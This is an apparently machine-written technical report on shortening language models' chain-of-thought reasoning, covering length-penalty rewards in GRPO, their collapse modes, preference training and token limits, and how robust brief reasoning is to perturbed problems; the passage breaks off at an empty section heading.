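# Brief chain-of-thought reasoning in language models and its robustness to distribution shift

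## What are brief reasoning and distribution shift?

A large language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before giving its final answer to a problem, it can write out intermediate steps, which are called its chain of thought or reasoning trace. People first got these traces by asking for them in the prompt. Developers later began to train for them with reinforcement learning, in which the model samples many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The resulting models are called reasoning models, and early examples include OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) describes this change as a shift in reasoning from a prompting problem to a training problem.

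Their traces are long. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) reports that on IMOAnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-27B wrote an average of 28,771 reasoning tokens per problem and Gemma 4 31B wrote 9,240. Longer traces are more expensive because providers charge by the token, and slower because models generate tokens one at a time. *Stop Overthinking* (Sui, Chuang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, gives o1's price as $60 per million generated tokens, so a trace of 28,771 tokens would cost about $1.73. When asked whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger in the survey's March 2025 test, QwQ-32B took 19 seconds to answer correctly and DeepSeek-R1 took 42.

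The survey uses "overthinking" to mean needlessly elaborate steps, often taken after the model has already reached the right answer. It defines efficient reasoning as work that optimises the length of the trace while preserving the ability to reason. It is hard to check that the ability is preserved, since a model can keep it on the problems its developers test and lose it on others.

### Four ways a trace comes to be short

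In this report, brief reasoning means a complete trace that is much shorter than a comparable model would write with no length constraint. Some training methods produce it by fine-tuning a model on its own shortest correct answers, as in *Concise-9B* (2026), and others by lowering the reward as the output grows.

An instruction can also produce brief reasoning without changing the model's weights. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) lists the simplest version, which adds "Be concise" to the prompt, and TALE, which estimates how many tokens a problem needs and writes that number into the prompt.

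A hard limit, by contrast, truncates the reasoning. Under budget forcing, the software inserts the marker that ends the thinking phase once the trace reaches a set number of tokens, and the model has to answer from whatever it has written. The trace may break off in the middle of a calculation, so its low token count provides little evidence about whether the model can reason well in few words.

Last, reasoning can become brief without anyone intending it. Rodionov and colleagues gave models the same problems in different contexts and counted the tokens they used. Gemini 3 Flash Preview averaged 12,927 tokens per science question when the question stood alone, but 3,334 when it came second in a conversation, after an unrelated problem. The model used 74% fewer tokens even though it was not asked to be brief or told of any limit.

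The number of tokens a model actually spends is a more useful measure than its token budget. *ReasonLab* (2026) reports configurations that used only 7% to 20% of their reasoning budget, so raising or lowering the cap somewhat would have had no effect. A response with fewer tokens can also have more steps. For one addition problem, *ChainPrune* (2026) gives a 242-token response with 13 steps and a 348-token response with 6. Models can also still reason when their thinking mode is switched off. In Rodionov and colleagues' test on 500 competition problems, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 8,003 reasoning tokens in thinking mode and still wrote 1,664-token responses in non-thinking mode, which is room for a good deal of working. Some researchers move the steps out of the text and into the model's internal numerical states. In *Efficient Inference for Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025)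 class this as implicit, latent reasoning, separate from compact reasoning that stays in words. Only compact reasoning in words counts as brief reasoning here.

### Types of shift

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the problems a model was trained on and the problems it is tested on. Outsiders rarely know exactly what a model was trained on, so most researchers change a well-known problem in a controlled way, which is called a perturbation. The table applies the main types of perturbation to one invented problem: *Mira buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives away 5 pencils. How many pencils does she have left?* The answer is 19.

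| Type of shift | The problem after the change | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| New wording or numbers | Omar buys 7 boxes of 8 pens and hands out 9 pens. How many pens remain? | 47 |
| Changed solution method | Mira buys some boxes of 6 pencils, gives away 5 pencils and has 19 left. How many boxes did she buy? | 4 |
| Removed premise | Mira buys 4 boxes of pencils and gives away 5 pencils. How many does she have left? | The box size is missing |
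| Contradictory premise | Mira buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils, 20 pencils in all, and gives away 5. How many does she have left? | The numbers conflict |
| More steps | Mira buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils, gives away 5, buys 2 more boxes, loses 1 pencil and splits the rest among 3 drawers. How many are in each drawer? | 10 |
| Another subject | Four molecules have 6 carbon atoms each, and a reaction removes 5 of the atoms. How many are left in the molecules? | 19 |
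| Another language | Mira compra 4 cajas de 6 lápices y regala 5 lápices. ¿Cuántos le quedan? | 19 |
| Irrelevant surrounding text | The shop opened in 1987 and stocks 12 kinds of paper. Mira buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives away 5 pencils. How many does she have left? | 19 |

Scoring depends on the type of change to the problem. A reworded problem keeps its answer, so a program can compare the model's number with the original one. If someone removes a premise or adds a contradictory one, the model should point this out, and giving a number counts as a failure. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, found that four models reliably refused questions with essential information missing but tended to compute an answer when the premise was impossible.

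Strong models can also do worse under the milder types of shift. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which entrants predict whether a model that answers a problem correctly will still answer correctly after the problem is changed. In its examples, GPT-5.2's score fell from 100% to 60% on one olympiad problem after a rewording, and Qwen3.5's fell from 100% to 10% on another when the organisers made it unsolvable. The organisers chose these cases to illustrate drops, so the cases don't show how common such drops are.

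The type of change that most reduces accuracy seems to depend on the problems. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, an entry to that competition, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) looked at which change was enough to cut accuracy by at least 25 points. On problems from MATH, a standard set of school competition problems, moving the same mathematics into a different setting did so for 86% of the problems that one 8-billion-parameter model had solved. On olympiad problems, the most frequent cause was an added contradictory premise (43% of cases across eight systems), and surface changes such as typos seldom mattered. The olympiad figure rests on only seven problems. Still, this difference is a good reason to distrust any single "robustness" score that pools the types of change, because two test sets with different mixtures could rank the same models in opposite orders.

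The unaltered problems usually come from a handful of benchmarks:

- **GSM8K**: grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic, much like the one about pencils.
- **MATH-500**: 500 high-school competition problems drawn from MATH.
- **AIME**: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for high-school students, with 30 problems a year across two papers.
- **GPQA**: multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level. Most tests use a harder subset of 198 questions, GPQA Diamond.
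- **LiveCodeBench**: programming-contest problems with their publication dates, so that testers can pick ones newer than a model's training data.

### The comparison that the question requires

To find out whether brevity makes a model fragile, one needs a long-reasoning and a short-reasoning version of the same model, and each has to attempt both the original and the shifted problems. That makes four accuracies. Here is an invented example, in per cent:

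| | Original problems | Shifted problems | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long version | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Short version | 88 | 70 | 18 |

The excess drop is the short version's drop minus the long version's, which is 18 − 10 = 8 points here. A developer who tested only the original problems would conclude that the shorter traces lower the score by only 2 points.

The left-hand column is needed because 70 being less than 80 doesn't show that the shift hurt the short version more. If the short version had scored 80 on the original problems, its drop would be 10 points, the same as the long version's. It would then be the weaker model on both sets of problems, but the shift would have hurt it no more than it hurt the long version.

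In a test reported in *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), reinforcement learning with a length penalty shortened the answers of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, from 78 tokens to 29 on GSM8K. The original model scored 53.9% on GSM8K and 15.3% on GSM-Hard, a version with larger numbers. The shortened model scored 35.6% and 8.1%. It lost 27.5 points under the shift while the original lost 38.6, so the excess drop is −11.1 points, although its GSM-Hard score alone, about half the original's, might suggest fragility.

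That negative figure is not very reassuring, because a model that starts at 35.6% has fewer points to lose. The original kept 28% of its accuracy and the shortened model kept 23%, so the shortened model did worse in proportion. Golsefid also defines collapse proportionally, as the first level of severity where a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its own baseline. In the invented example, the short version would barely count as collapsed (70 is 79.5% of 88) and the long version would not. Points and proportions mostly agree when the two versions start from similar accuracies, but when they start far apart, a reader needs both versions' accuracies before and after the shift.

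The rest of the set-up also has to stay fixed. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares each compressed model with its uncompressed original, using the same prompts, sampling settings, judges and length-counting rules for both. Comparing versions of one model also helps control for contamination, which occurs when test problems appear in the training data. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory. A long and a short version of one model probably share most of that memory, whereas two unrelated models may not.

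Even in a careful design, the shift can change the length of the traces. When Rodionov and colleagues put a long stretch of Shakespeare in front of the olympiad problems, Qwen3.5-27B's average trace shrank from 28,771 tokens to 16,415 and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. Changes of wording can have the opposite effect on length. *MSCR* (2025) reports that models often wrote longer responses to perturbed questions, in some cases about twice as long on average. Each of the four cells therefore needs a token count alongside its accuracy.

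### How much of a difference is noise

Many of these comparisons use small test sets. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool and estimates how much the score would vary with another draw. If a model answers each of n questions once and gets a share p right, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% accuracy on a 30-problem contest, this is √(0.25/30), or about 9 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 32% to 68%. Even this interval may be too narrow, since Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the standard method tends to give error bars that are too small on sets of fewer than a few hundred questions.

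An excess drop is calculated from four scores, so it includes the noise in each. With the invented accuracies above, 30 problems per cell and independent errors, its standard error would be about 14 points, so an excess drop of 8 points could easily be noise. With 500 problems per cell, the standard error would fall to about 3.4 points, and the same drop would be fairly good evidence of a real effect.

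Researchers can reduce this error without adding new problems. If both versions attempt the same questions, Miller recommends taking the difference question by question, which removes the noise from some questions being hard for both versions. This pairing halves the variance of the difference when the two scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5. Repeated attempts at each question also help. In Miller's worked example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, a second attempt cuts the variance by a third, and further attempts can bring the total reduction to at most two thirds. For the 30-problem contest, that would lower the standard error from 9 points to about 5 at best.

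Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each and found that scores on small benchmarks such as AIME 2024 varied by 5 to 15 points when only the random seed changed. They recommend at least ten runs. However, repeated runs of a finished model don't show how different the model might have been if it had been trained again. *Projected Distillation* (2026) reports three training runs that differed only in their seed and scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on MATH-500. A study that trains one brief model and tests it many times therefore provides very little evidence about the training method, even if it measures that model precisely.

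When a model attempts each problem several times, there are also two ways to report the result. Mean accuracy is the share of all attempts that succeed, while pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With k = 8, pass@k can be much higher than mean accuracy. For example, a model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), the same model scored 27.7% on AIME 2024 by mean accuracy and 56.5% by pass@8.

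*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that for large k, pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts, mainly measures whether a model can succeed at all and hides how reliably it does so. This matters particularly for brief reasoning, because shortening the reasoning could make a model less reliable without lowering pass@k. If a model solved every shifted problem in all eight attempts with long reasoning but in only four of eight with short reasoning, its pass@8 would stay at 100% while its mean accuracy fell from 100% to 50%. A user who gets a single answer to each problem would notice that drop in accuracy.

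## How are models trained to reason in fewer tokens?

Developers have three main ways to shorten a model's reasoning. They can change the reward in reinforcement learning so that short correct answers score higher, fine-tune the model on short answers selected in advance, or make it solve several problems within one token budget. Each can roughly halve the token count with little loss of accuracy on some familiar mathematics benchmarks. Reinforcement learning is the most common choice, but some rewards produce models that almost stop reasoning, because of how the training algorithm compares answers with one another.

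### How GRPO scores a group of answers

Most of these reinforcement learning methods use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem the model samples a group of answers, often 8 or 16, and a program gives each one a reward, such as 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then turns each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

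Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. An answer's advantage depends on the rewards of the other answers in its group. In a group of four, a correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 if it is the only correct one, but +0.58 if three are correct. If all four receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

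GRPO can change answer length even when the reward has no length term. *Cliff* (2026) shows that GRPO pushes towards longer answers only when the correct answers in a group are longer than the wrong ones. Wrong answers are often longer, so training for accuracy alone can save tokens. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, with a reward for accuracy and correct formatting. Its answers on MATH-500 shrank by 26%, from 5,553 tokens to 4,091, while its accuracy stayed at 88.8%. Part of the saving attributed to any length penalty may therefore come from the reinforcement learning itself.

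### Penalising every answer for its length

The simplest length penalty subtracts an amount proportional to the answer's length from every reward. Suppose a model gives four wrong answers of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, and the penalty is 0.01 per 1,000 tokens. The last column shows what would happen if the longest answer were correct instead.

| Length | Reward if wrong | Advantage, all four wrong | Advantage, longest one correct |
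|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.01 | +1.34 | −0.55 |
| 2,000 | −0.02 | +0.45 | −0.58 |
| 3,000 | −0.03 | −0.45 | −0.60 |
| 4,000 | −0.04 | −1.34 | +1.73 |

When all four answers are wrong, the shortest gets an advantage of +1.34, so training rewards brevity without correctness. A weaker length penalty doesn't help, because dividing it by 100 would also divide both the rewards' standard deviation and the gaps between rewards by 100, leaving the advantages unchanged. A single correct answer mostly prevents this, since the wrong answers then all get negative advantages of similar size. The effect is therefore strongest on problems the model always fails.

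Lee and colleagues tested this kind of penalty on Qwen3-1.7B, subtracting up to 0.3 from every answer's reward in proportion to the answer's length. After 400 training steps, the model scored 86.8% on MATH-500 with 41% fewer tokens. But by step 1,200, its accuracy had fallen to 68.0% and its average answer had shrunk to 561 tokens, a tenth of the original length. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 30% to zero.

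Their explanation is broadly the one in the table. The problem is that the advantages stay large however trivial the differences in length between wrong answers become, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the differences. They also argue that the advantages grow without limit as the wrong answers become similar in length, but no advantage in a group of 16 can exceed about 3.9.

Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. They varied the weight of the length term on wrong answers, and the model collapsed even at a weight of 0.01, a thirtieth of the weight of the bonus for short correct answers. But the formula they print for these runs gives longer wrong answers a higher reward, the opposite of what their theory requires. Either the formula contains a misprint or the runs collapsed for another reason, so the run with the uniform penalty is better evidence for the mechanism.

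### Penalising only correct answers

If the length term applies only to correct answers, every answer in a group gets the same reward when all of them are wrong. Their advantages are then zero, so the group does not train the model to make its wrong answers shorter.

This removes one cause of collapse but leaves another. If the four answers in the table were all correct, a bonus for brevity would still give the shortest an advantage of +1.34, however small the bonus. Problems that the model always solves therefore keep training it to shorten its answers, even when they are already about as short as they can safely be. Lee and colleagues trained two models with the same correct-only reward but different random seeds. One collapsed to 59.6% on MATH-500, with answers of 591 tokens. The other, which they classed as stable, finished at 84.4% with 2,255 tokens.

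That "stable" model had lost much of its ability on harder problems. Its accuracy fell from 55.3% to 33.2% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, and from 30% to 10% on AIME 2025. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by only 4.4 points, so a developer who tested only on that benchmark would have missed the larger losses.

Correct-only penalties may also fail more often than the paper's summary suggests. The summary counts one collapse among six runs with correct-only or all-or-nothing length rewards. But the paper's version of another method, GRPO-LEAD, gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length, and that model also collapsed, falling to 55.8% on MATH-500.

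Wrong answers can still distort a correct-only penalty indirectly. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, consider a reward of 1 − γℓ for a correct answer of ℓ tokens and 0 for a wrong one. If a share p of the group is correct and the correct answers average L tokens, a correct answer's advantage before division by the standard deviation is

(1 − p) − γ(ℓ − pL)

GRPO compares a correct answer's length, ℓ, with pL, where p is the fraction of answers that are correct and L is the average length of those correct answers. A fair comparison would use L. If a quarter of the answers are correct and those average 4,000 tokens, GRPO treats a correct answer of 4,000 tokens as 3,000 tokens too long. To correct this, Peng and colleagues compare the lengths of correct answers only with each other and weaken the penalty on harder problems.

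Peng and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces, on 2,470 competition problems. With the linear penalty, its GSM8K answers shrank from 1,683 tokens to 421 and its accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.1%. On the two hardest of their four benchmarks, its answers shrank much less and its accuracy rose slightly. With the remedy, the model scored 85.0% on GSM8K using 1,211 tokens.

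Lee and colleagues designed their own method, ACOER (June 2026), to prevent both kinds of collapse. It has three parts:

- **Correct answers only.** Wrong answers get no length term.
- **A moving yardstick.** The bonus depends on an answer's length relative to 85% of the recent average for correct answers. With a fixed yardstick, the bonus would keep growing as the model's answers got shorter.
- **An adjustable weight.** The weight of the bonus starts at 0.02 and rises by 2% at a time. If accuracy has fallen by more than 2 points over the last 100 steps, the weight falls by 5% instead.

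After 1,200 steps, the ACOER model scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than the original. Its OlympiadBench score was unchanged at 55.3%, with 46% fewer tokens, so it avoided the hidden loss seen with the simpler reward. However, it lost 3.8 points on the hardest fifth of MATH's difficulty scale. These results come from one run of one 1.7-billion-parameter model, which isn't enough to establish that ACOER is reliable, since the simpler reward looked acceptable on MATH-500 in one run and collapsed in another.

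Other researchers restrict the penalty further. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) penalises a long answer only if the model already solves the problem and has produced a shorter answer. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) penalises only the tokens after the first correct answer in the trace, so a model is not penalised for correcting an early mistake. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) divides the penalty among parts of the trace according to their function. *Know When to Stop* (2026) notes that penalties based on token counts penalise necessary work as much as waste, and these designs respond to that weakness.

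### L1: a length stated in the prompt

All the methods so far leave the user with whatever length the training produced. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model to follow a length in the prompt. They added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each training problem, with the number drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. Let C be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, T the target and n the number of tokens in the output. The rewards for the two versions of L1 are:

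Exact: C − α·|T − n|

Max: C · clip(α·(T − n) + δ, 0, 1)

The clip function replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Aggarwal and Welleck set α to 0.0003 in the Exact reward and δ to 0.5. Using the same α for both, a target of 2,000 tokens gives these rewards:

| Answer | Exact | Max |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.7 | 0.2 |
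| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.3 | 0 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 0 | 0 |

Exact rewards a model for matching the target length, even if it could have finished sooner. Max uses the target as an upper limit and gives correct answers a higher reward for staying below it. The Max reward falls gradually past the target, so a correct answer that runs slightly over still earns more than a wrong one.

Exact applies its length term to wrong answers, the feature that caused trouble above. But in a group of wrong answers, the one closest to the target length gets the highest advantage. Because the target varies from problem to problem, the length term doesn't constantly push answers towards zero length, which is probably why training stayed stable.

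Aggarwal and Welleck trained DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small mathematics model, for 700 steps with the Exact reward and then for 120 with Max. On mathematics, L1-Exact's average output length was within about 3% of the requested length, but the error was larger in other subjects. At limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1, which had learned to plan for a short answer, scored 20 to 25 points higher than S1, a budget-forcing method in which software interrupts the model's reasoning.

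The length limits do more harm on hard problems. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, compared a 7-billion-parameter L1-Max with the original model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. On GSM8K the two had nearly the same accuracy and length. On AIME 2024, L1-Max used 3,560 tokens and scored 25.0%, while the original used 13,411 tokens and scored 51.5%.

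### Rewarding correct answers under a target length

A simpler reward gives 1 to a correct answer within a target length and 0 to everything else. Researchers often call this a truncation reward because training can cut off each answer at the target length. The trained model has no such cut-off and can write short, complete traces.

The disadvantage is that many groups of answers provide no training signal. *DLER* (Liu, Dong et al., 2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a 4,000-token target and 16 answers per problem. Early in training, all 16 answers received zero on about half of the problems, mostly because they were too long. Later, all 16 succeeded on close to 40% of the problems, and these easy problems shortened the model's answers to about 2,000 tokens, well below the target.

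To fix this, they changed the training algorithm but kept the reward. They skipped problems where all 16 rewards were equal and calculated the standard deviation over the whole batch of problems instead of each group. They also relaxed a cap on how much one update can raise a token's probability, because the cap often affected words that start a new line of reasoning, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". The resulting model scored 55.6% on AIME 2024 with 3,230 tokens, while the original scored 55.4% with 13,241.

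Liu and colleagues tried other length rewards, including L1-Max, in the same recipe. The rewards traded accuracy for length but gave no overall improvement, and the team concluded that the algorithm matters more than the reward formula. That seems right for the rewards they name, but L1-Max and the truncation reward both give every wrong answer zero. The result is therefore little evidence about penalties on long wrong answers, where the collapses above occurred.

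Designers also have to decide how much reward to give a correct answer that exceeds the target length. *HMPO* (2026) gives it zero, the same as a wrong answer. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding model, is gentler. A successful attempt of n tokens gets 1 − α·ln(n/N) if n exceeds N, the number of tokens allowed without penalty. An attempt that solves the task but hits a hard limit gets 0.5. *LACONIC* (2026) sets a target for the average length and adjusts the strength of the penalty during training to keep the model near it.

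The target length could also differ between problems. According to *The Halt Vector* (2026), a single limit left about 52% of 3,000 sampled problems without a useful training signal, whereas limits based on each problem's own correct answers left about 1% without one. In training, however, the best set of individual limits shortened the reasoning by 4.5%, less than the 5.9% achieved with an ordinary length penalty, although it gave higher accuracy (83.0% against 80.3%).

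### The Art of Efficient Reasoning

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, spent about 0.2 million GPU hours comparing such choices under one protocol. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 competition problems. In the basic set-up, the model sampled eight answers per problem, each up to 16,000 tokens long, and the target length was 4,000 tokens. They tested the trained model on five mathematics benchmarks and LiveCodeBench, with output limits from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens.

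Training went through two stages. In the first, the average answer length fell quickly, for example from 6,000 tokens to 2,000, and so did the model's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. In the second, the length stayed roughly level while accuracy recovered or improved. A model tested in the middle of training could therefore be at its least accurate, because it has not yet learned to use the shorter length well.

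#### The ranking of rewards depends on the output limit

Wu and colleagues compared the truncation reward with two published alternatives, one from the Kimi k1.5 model and one called Laser. In the table, ℓ is the answer's length, T is the target, and s runs from 0 for the shortest answer in the group to 1 for the longest. Wu and colleagues set α to 0.4.

| Reward | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
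|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 1 if ℓ ≤ T, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Kimi | 1 + α(0.5 − s) | α(0.5 − s) or 0, whichever is lower |
| Laser | 1 + α if ℓ < T, otherwise 1 | 0 |

The Kimi reward did best with an output limit of 2,000 tokens, but it can look like the worst choice at 32,000, where the model trained with it underwent what Wu and colleagues call a reasoning collapse. Laser's accuracy at 32,000 tokens first fell and then recovered.

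The reversal makes sense because any answer unfinished at the 2,000-token limit counts as wrong, so a model can score higher just by finishing more answers. Under a 32,000-token limit, nearly every answer finishes, and the score depends on how well the model reasons. Kimi's reward is also the only one of the three that penalises long wrong answers. For the four wrong answers in the earlier example, it gives the two shortest an advantage of +0.82 each and the longest −1.63.

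#### Training on hard problems only

Wu and colleagues also divided the training problems by how often the model solved them. When they trained only on problems it solved at most half the time, training collapsed. Entropy rose sharply, answers became very short and accuracy fell. Training was stable on only the easier problems, and the resulting model scored about as well on AIME 2025 as one trained on the full set.

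They attribute the collapse partly to a length penalty on wrong answers, but the truncation reward they used gives wrong answers zero at any length. Their appendix has a better explanation. Successes are rare on hard problems, so GRPO gives each one a large advantage (+1.73 for one in four, as above). The few short, correct answers then have a very large influence on training, and the model may learn to be brief before it learns to solve the problems.

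Sampling more answers per problem produces more successful ones. Increasing the number from 8 to 24 made answers shorten faster and raised mean accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks, but it barely improved the chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts. Reusing answers sampled from older versions of the model also sped up training. With the oldest answers, however, entropy rose sharply after 400 steps and the model's answers began to get longer again.

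#### Wrong and overlong answers

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues excluded certain kinds of answer from the update instead of giving them zero. A dash marks the excluded answers, "short" means under the 4,000-token target, and "long" means over it.

| Short, correct | Long, correct | Short, wrong | Long, wrong | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Stable |
| 1 | 0 | – | – | Length collapsed |
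| 1 | – | – | 0 | Length collapsed |
| 1 | – | 0 | 0 | More accurate, slightly longer |
| 1 | – | 0 | – | Overlong answers, nearly all wrong |

In both collapses, every short answer in the update had a reward of 1 and every long answer had a reward of 0. Length alone predicted the reward, so the model could learn to shorten its answers without learning to make them correct. Short wrong answers have to stay in the update so that brevity alone doesn't predict a reward of 1. Ignoring every long answer caused the opposite problem, because nothing then discouraged the model from exceeding the length limit.

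The best trade-off came from stopping every sampled answer at the 4,000-token target during training. This made wrong answers closer in length to correct ones, so length predicted the reward less well.

#### Results on larger models

Finally, Wu and colleagues applied their recipe to seven Qwen3 models. For the models whose settings they list, the targets were looser, at 6,000 to 16,000 tokens. The table shows results on AIME 2025 before and after training, with eight attempts per problem.

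| Model | Mean accuracy (%) | Solved in any of eight attempts (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 13.3 → 24.6 | 26.7 → 36.7 | 14,900 → 8,900 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.0 → 38.8 | 60.0 → 60.0 | 17,700 → 11,200 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 45.4 → 46.7 | 66.7 → 70.0 | 9,100 → 4,800 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 75.8 → 76.3 | 90.0 → 86.7 | 20,900 → 16,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.8 → 67.1 | 86.7 → 83.3 | 17,900 → 12,800 |
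| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 60.8 → 60.8 | 83.3 → 76.7 | 6,900 → 5,100 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 84.2 → 86.3 | 96.7 → 96.7 | 17,300 → 14,800 |

Mean accuracy held or rose for every model. But for three of the four strongest models, the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts fell. These models solved a smaller set of problems more consistently. They probably stopped solving problems that the original models solved only occasionally, and harder or altered problems are more likely to be of that kind.

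The evidence for this is weak, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. The drops were one problem for two of the models and two for Qwen3-30B-Instruct. On a larger private test covering ten subjects, the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts also fell slightly for both 30B models, from 37.6% to 36.9% and from 44.6% to 43.1%, but mean accuracy on that test fell a little too. The results in the table also come from different points in training, between step 100 and step 1,440. If Wu and colleagues picked those points by their AIME scores, the gains in mean accuracy are somewhat inflated.

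### Preference training and imitation

Preference training needs no reward during training, only pairs of answers. Hong and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each problem and kept the problems that the model solved all 16 times. They marked the shortest answer as preferred and the longest as rejected. The standard training objective for such pairs, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), minimises

−log σ(β·[change in log-probability of the short answer − change in log-probability of the long answer])

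where σ is the logistic function, β sets the strength of the preference, and the changes are relative to the model before training. Only the difference between the two changes matters. A model can therefore reduce the loss by making *both* answers less likely, as long as the long one falls further. *ChainPrune* reports exactly this failure, with lower accuracy across benchmarks, and found that an extra term for raising the short answer's own probability largely fixed it.

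That extra term seems to have a price. In Hong and colleagues' comparison, DPO alone cut answers on MATH-500 by 33%, while a method that includes such a term cut them by 26%. Their own objective, which counterbalances the term's effect, cut them by 52% after only 50 steps on about 800 pairs. Accuracy went from 92.2% to 91.4% on MATH-500 and from 51.5% to 48.8% on AIME 2024. (They call it LCPO, which is also Aggarwal and Welleck's name for the unrelated method behind L1.)

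Hong and colleagues also trained a model on problems it had never solved, so every preferred answer was short and wrong. It still scored 92.0% on MATH-500, with 26% fewer tokens. The model seems to have learned to prefer shorter answers almost regardless of whether they were correct. This did no visible harm in such a brief training run, but it means the preference pairs do little to keep the shorter reasoning sound.

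An even simpler method is imitation, which in its basic form fine-tunes the model on its own shortest correct answers. *DAST* (2025) uses this as a baseline. Hong and colleagues found that it shortened GSM8K answers by 52% but MATH-500 answers by only 10%, and lowered GSM8K accuracy by 2.4 points. *Less is More Tokens* (2025) found that imitation mainly shortened outputs, DPO mainly improved accuracy, and using imitation first and then DPO combined the benefits. *Hint Tuning* (2026) adapts the length of the training traces to the difficulty of each problem.

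How the traces are shortened also matters. In *Zipping the Thought*, Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) built an artificial task where they could merge several reasoning steps into one or leave steps out. Models needed more training examples when the steps were coarser. When steps were left out, the models tended to memorise, which suggests they would struggle with unfamiliar problems. Later reinforcement learning split the merged steps up again, so a model may partly undo its compression when it is trained for correctness.

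With some simplifications, reinforcement learning for shorter reasoning becomes a form of imitation. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed two parts of GRPO: the group normalisation, which can turn tiny differences in length into large advantages, and the penalty for drifting from the original model. With a truncation reward, the resulting method was equivalent to fine-tuning the model on its own correct, short answers, sampled afresh as training proceeds. It cut traces by up to 80% while keeping the original accuracy.

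### Solving several problems within one budget

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used no explicit length reward in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*. They put three problems in one prompt and allowed 5,120 tokens for the whole response. The reward depended on the share of correct answers and on their format. A model that used too many tokens on the first problem could run out before the third, so it had to reason briefly to score well.

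The models stayed brief when they later received one problem at a time. Qwen3-4B-Thinking used 16% to 32% fewer tokens and scored higher on all five mathematics benchmarks. Its AIME 2025 score rose from 70.0% to 83.3%, a gain of four problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model used 40% to 63% fewer tokens and gained on three benchmarks, but lost 6.7 points on AIME 2025 and 3.8 on MATH-500. Yang and colleagues describe the method as a "free lunch", which fits the larger model better than the smaller one. The smaller model also shortened its reasoning much more, so these results don't show whether the difference in accuracy came from model size or the amount of compression.

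They also argue that a shared budget is fundamentally better than a length penalty, because both versions of the penalty they tried made training collapse. But both versions penalised wrong answers as well as correct ones. The comparison therefore confirms that penalising wrong answers for their length is dangerous, but it does not show whether a shared budget would beat a penalty on correct answers alone.

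## What does a token limit do to accuracy?

A token limit stops a model whether or not it has finished reasoning, whereas training can teach it to finish in fewer tokens. Accuracy under a limit therefore depends on how many traces finish in time and how the unfinished ones are handled. Under a tight limit, a model often scores far lower with its thinking mode on than off, because its longer traces rarely finish.

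### Finished and unfinished traces

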